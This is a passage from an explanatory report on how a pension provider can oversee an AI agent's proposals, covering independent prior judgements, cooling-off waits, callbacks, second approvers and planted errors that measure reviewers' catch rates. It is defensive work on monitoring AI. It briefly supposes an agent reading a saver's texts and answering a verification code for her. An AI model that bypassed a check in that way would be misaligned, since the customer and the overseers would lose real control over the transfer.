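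Recording a judgement first also doesn't make people independent of the advice. In the Korean pension experiment, everyone chose a portfolio before seeing the AI's recommendation, and most then moved towards it. Still, recording a judgement takes the trustees little effort and leaves useful evidence. Each could write down how much of the fund should be in shares, and why, before opening the agent's paper. If the whole board then moves to the agent's figure, the chair can ask what changed their minds. Before her agent shows her the £600 saving in charges, the saver might state whether she wants a guaranteed income.

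In a smaller version of the same idea, the approver types the amount and the recipient from her own knowledge or a separate document, and the system compares them with the order. If the Citigroup trader had typed "$58m" beside the final total of $196bn, software could have stopped the trade without anyone having to notice the discrepancy. This is an inference from one accident, not an experimental result. The method fails if the approver copies the figure from the screen, so the screen should hide it until she has entered hers. The check also can't detect when the right amount is going into the wrong investment.

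A cooling-off period gives the approver time to consult someone and recover from pressure or panic. Since October 2024, UK banks have been able to hold a payment they suspect is fraudulent for up to 72 hours longer than usual. A week's delay would cost the saver about £12 in higher charges. A 1% move in share prices during the wait would raise or lower the proceeds of the trustees' £200 million sale by £2 million.

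The wait is useful only if it comes before the irreversible step and the person spends some of it thinking about the decision. Buçinca's participants had a puzzle to think about for 30 seconds, but a saver who waits a week may forget the request. During that week, her provider could send her the old scheme's letter and the strongest reason for staying, and then ask again.

### A phone call and a second approver

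Calling the customer through a separate channel can expose a fraudulent request that looks genuine on screen. FINRA's *Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) describes criminals who combine stolen customer information with a hacked or imitation email address to request a transfer to someone else's account. It suggests that brokers review requests to pay accounts the customer has not used before. For such requests, a pension provider should ring the saver on a number it already holds, because it can't trust a number in the request or a familiar voice on an incoming call.

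Ten-minute calls about 2,000 payments a year would take 333 hours and cost about £10,000 at £30 an hour. That is less than half the average pension-scam loss of £21,000 reported in 2022, so the calls would pay for themselves if they stopped one such fraud every two years. But they wouldn't stop a saver who sincerely wants to make a bad transfer. The agent must also have no access to the channel used for the check, because a code sent to the saver's phone proves very little if her agent can read her texts and answer for her.

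Evidence from hospitals, many of which require two nurses to check high-risk medicines, gives only weak support for adding a second approver. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* found a 30% lower risk of missed doses with double-checking, but it cites a systematic review that found too little evidence that two checks produce fewer errors than one. Most of the comparative studies in that review hadn't established whether the second check was independent.

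When two nurses double-check something, the second may only confirm what the first has told her. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* calls this a "primed" check and notes that a completed record doesn't prove that anyone checked independently. Nurses were less likely to double-check properly when they were interrupted, had a heavy workload, had no colleague available or believed the check was unnecessary.

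The three reviewers of the Revlon payment shared a mistaken belief. Similarly, a second pension reviewer would add little if she read the same screen with the first reviewer's "approved" at the top. She should work from the old scheme's record, without seeing the first reviewer's decision, and write down what income the member would lose. This roughly doubles the staff time, so a provider should reserve it for irreversible decisions.

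### Planting errors to measure the catch rate

A provider can't judge its reviewers by how often they approve. If 1% of an agent's proposals are bad, a perfect reviewer approves 99%, and someone who never reads them approves 100%. Over 500 proposals, the difference is only five approvals. A reviewer who refused five sound proposals and accepted all five bad ones would also have an approval rate of 99%.

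Airport security has the same problem. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* distinguishes four outcomes, depending on whether a bag contains a prohibited item and whether the officer sends it for a search. The catch rate depends only on the bags that contain a prohibited item, and the false-alarm rate only on those that don't. But in daily work, nobody knows how many bags with prohibited items got through.

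Many airports test baggage screeners with false threats. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that software adds stored images of bombs, guns or knives to X-ray images of real luggage. The airport can count how many an officer finds, and the officer learns the result. The false images also make threats appear more often, which matters because people miss more of what they seldom see.

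Planted errors could help pension reviewers in the same way. The invented administrator's agent makes 10,000 proposals a year and gets 20 wrong. If the administrator adds 100 planted errors, its reviewers will see one error in every 84 proposals instead of one in 500. This may make them more alert, so their score measures their performance only while the planting continues.

A perfect score on a small test doesn't show that a reviewer rarely misses errors. Suppose a reviewer catches all 30 planted errors. If her true miss rate were 9.5%, she would still have about a 5% chance of a perfect score, because 0.905 to the 30th power is about 0.05. The result therefore can't rule out a miss rate of nearly 10% at 95% confidence. When a test produces no misses, dividing three by the number of planted errors gives roughly the highest miss rate that remains plausible.

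| Planted errors | Missed | Highest plausible miss rate, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 30 | 1 | 14.9% |
| 30 | 3 | 23.9% |
| 59 | 0 | 5.0% |
| 100 | 4 | 8.9% |
| 299 | 0 | 1.0% |

These figures assume that the planted errors resemble real ones and that each is an independent test. Thirty copies of the same wrong account number would mostly test whether the reviewer can spot that number.

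To test the check, a provider could pay volunteers to use the same screen with an imaginary pension pot, as researchers do, and plant errors for them to catch. It shouldn't plant errors in real pension requests, because customers might act on them. To tell reliably whether a new screen raises the share of errors caught from 40% to 60%, the provider would need about 100 volunteers for each version, with one planted error per person. Volunteers have less at stake than real customers, so the provider should also contact a sample of customers after they approve a transfer, while they can still cancel, and ask what they think they are giving up.

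### A test plan for a pension provider

The plan below is for a provider whose staff review 10,000 of an agent's proposals a year. The limits are examples. If the agent gets 20 proposals wrong, staff miss 10% of those errors and each missed error costs £40,000, the members or the provider will lose £80,000 a year. A provider that can't accept that loss needs a stricter limit and more planted errors.

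| Measure | How to obtain it | Limit | What to change if the result is outside the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate of the whole check | Add 100 planted errors a year to the agent's output, before any automatic control | No more than 4 get through | Suspend the agent's authority for that type of decision and have staff check each case against the original record |
| Catch rate of the reviewers | Send another 100 straight to them, past the automatic controls | At least 60% caught | Give reviewers evidence the agent didn't choose, or move the task to a hard block or a specialist |
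| False alarms | Have a senior colleague recheck every refusal | No more than 5% of sound proposals refused | Correct the rule or screen that causes the most |
| Review time | Record how long the file was open and whether the reviewer looked at the original record | No more than 5% of approvals without opening it | Reduce the caseload |
| Decline over a session | Place half of the reviewers' planted errors in the first 20 cases and half after the 50th | The catch rate falls by less than 20 points | Shorten sessions and mix in other work |
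| Records | Ask someone uninvolved to reconstruct 20 decisions each quarter | All 20 | Allow no new version of the agent until the gaps are closed |

The provider has to measure the whole check as well as the reviewers, because few people in the published experiments would meet a 90% standard on their own. Even with Hossain's best screen, participants approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. The reviewers need a separate set of planted errors, because the automatic controls would stop most of the others before the reviewers saw them. Even reviewers with a high score add no protection if they catch only errors that those controls would also have caught.

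Review time can be a warning sign, but it doesn't measure the quality of a review. Hossain's participants took longest with the chronological log but did slightly better with the rearranged version. With 50 planted errors in each half of a session, a fall in the share caught from 80% to 70% could easily be chance, so the limit for the decline is 20 points.

Besides the proposal, the screen and the answer, each record should list the documents the reviewer opened. FINRA suggests that firms also consider keeping the AI's prompts and outputs and recording the model version. If the catch rate drops after an update, the provider can then check whether the agent has started making a different kind of mistake. Record-keeping rules may require more.

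Ordinary software outside the agent should hold the list of planted errors and refuse to carry out any of them, even after approval. The errors should cover different dangers, including a changed bank account, a lost guarantee, a transfer to the wrong fund and missing data. Staff should know that the provider plants errors, but not when. Managers should use the results to improve the system rather than to punish reviewers, because reviewers who fear punishment for a miss may refuse anything unusual. Reviewing 200 planted cases a year at five minutes each takes about 17 hours, and creating realistic ones will probably take longer.

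When the check fails, the provider should restrict the agent before looking for the cause. It should then change one thing at a time and test again with new errors after each change. Reminding reviewers to be careful doesn't count as a change. The provider could, for example, halve the caseload and test again before redesigning the screen.

The limit of four misses in 100 is deliberately hard to meet. A check that truly misses 10% of errors has only about a 2% chance of passing, but one that misses 5% will fail more than half the time. A provider that finds this too strict can plant more errors, which separates good checks from poor ones more reliably. The provider shouldn't repeat the test until the check passes, because with four attempts a check that misses 10% has about a 9% chance of passing at least once.
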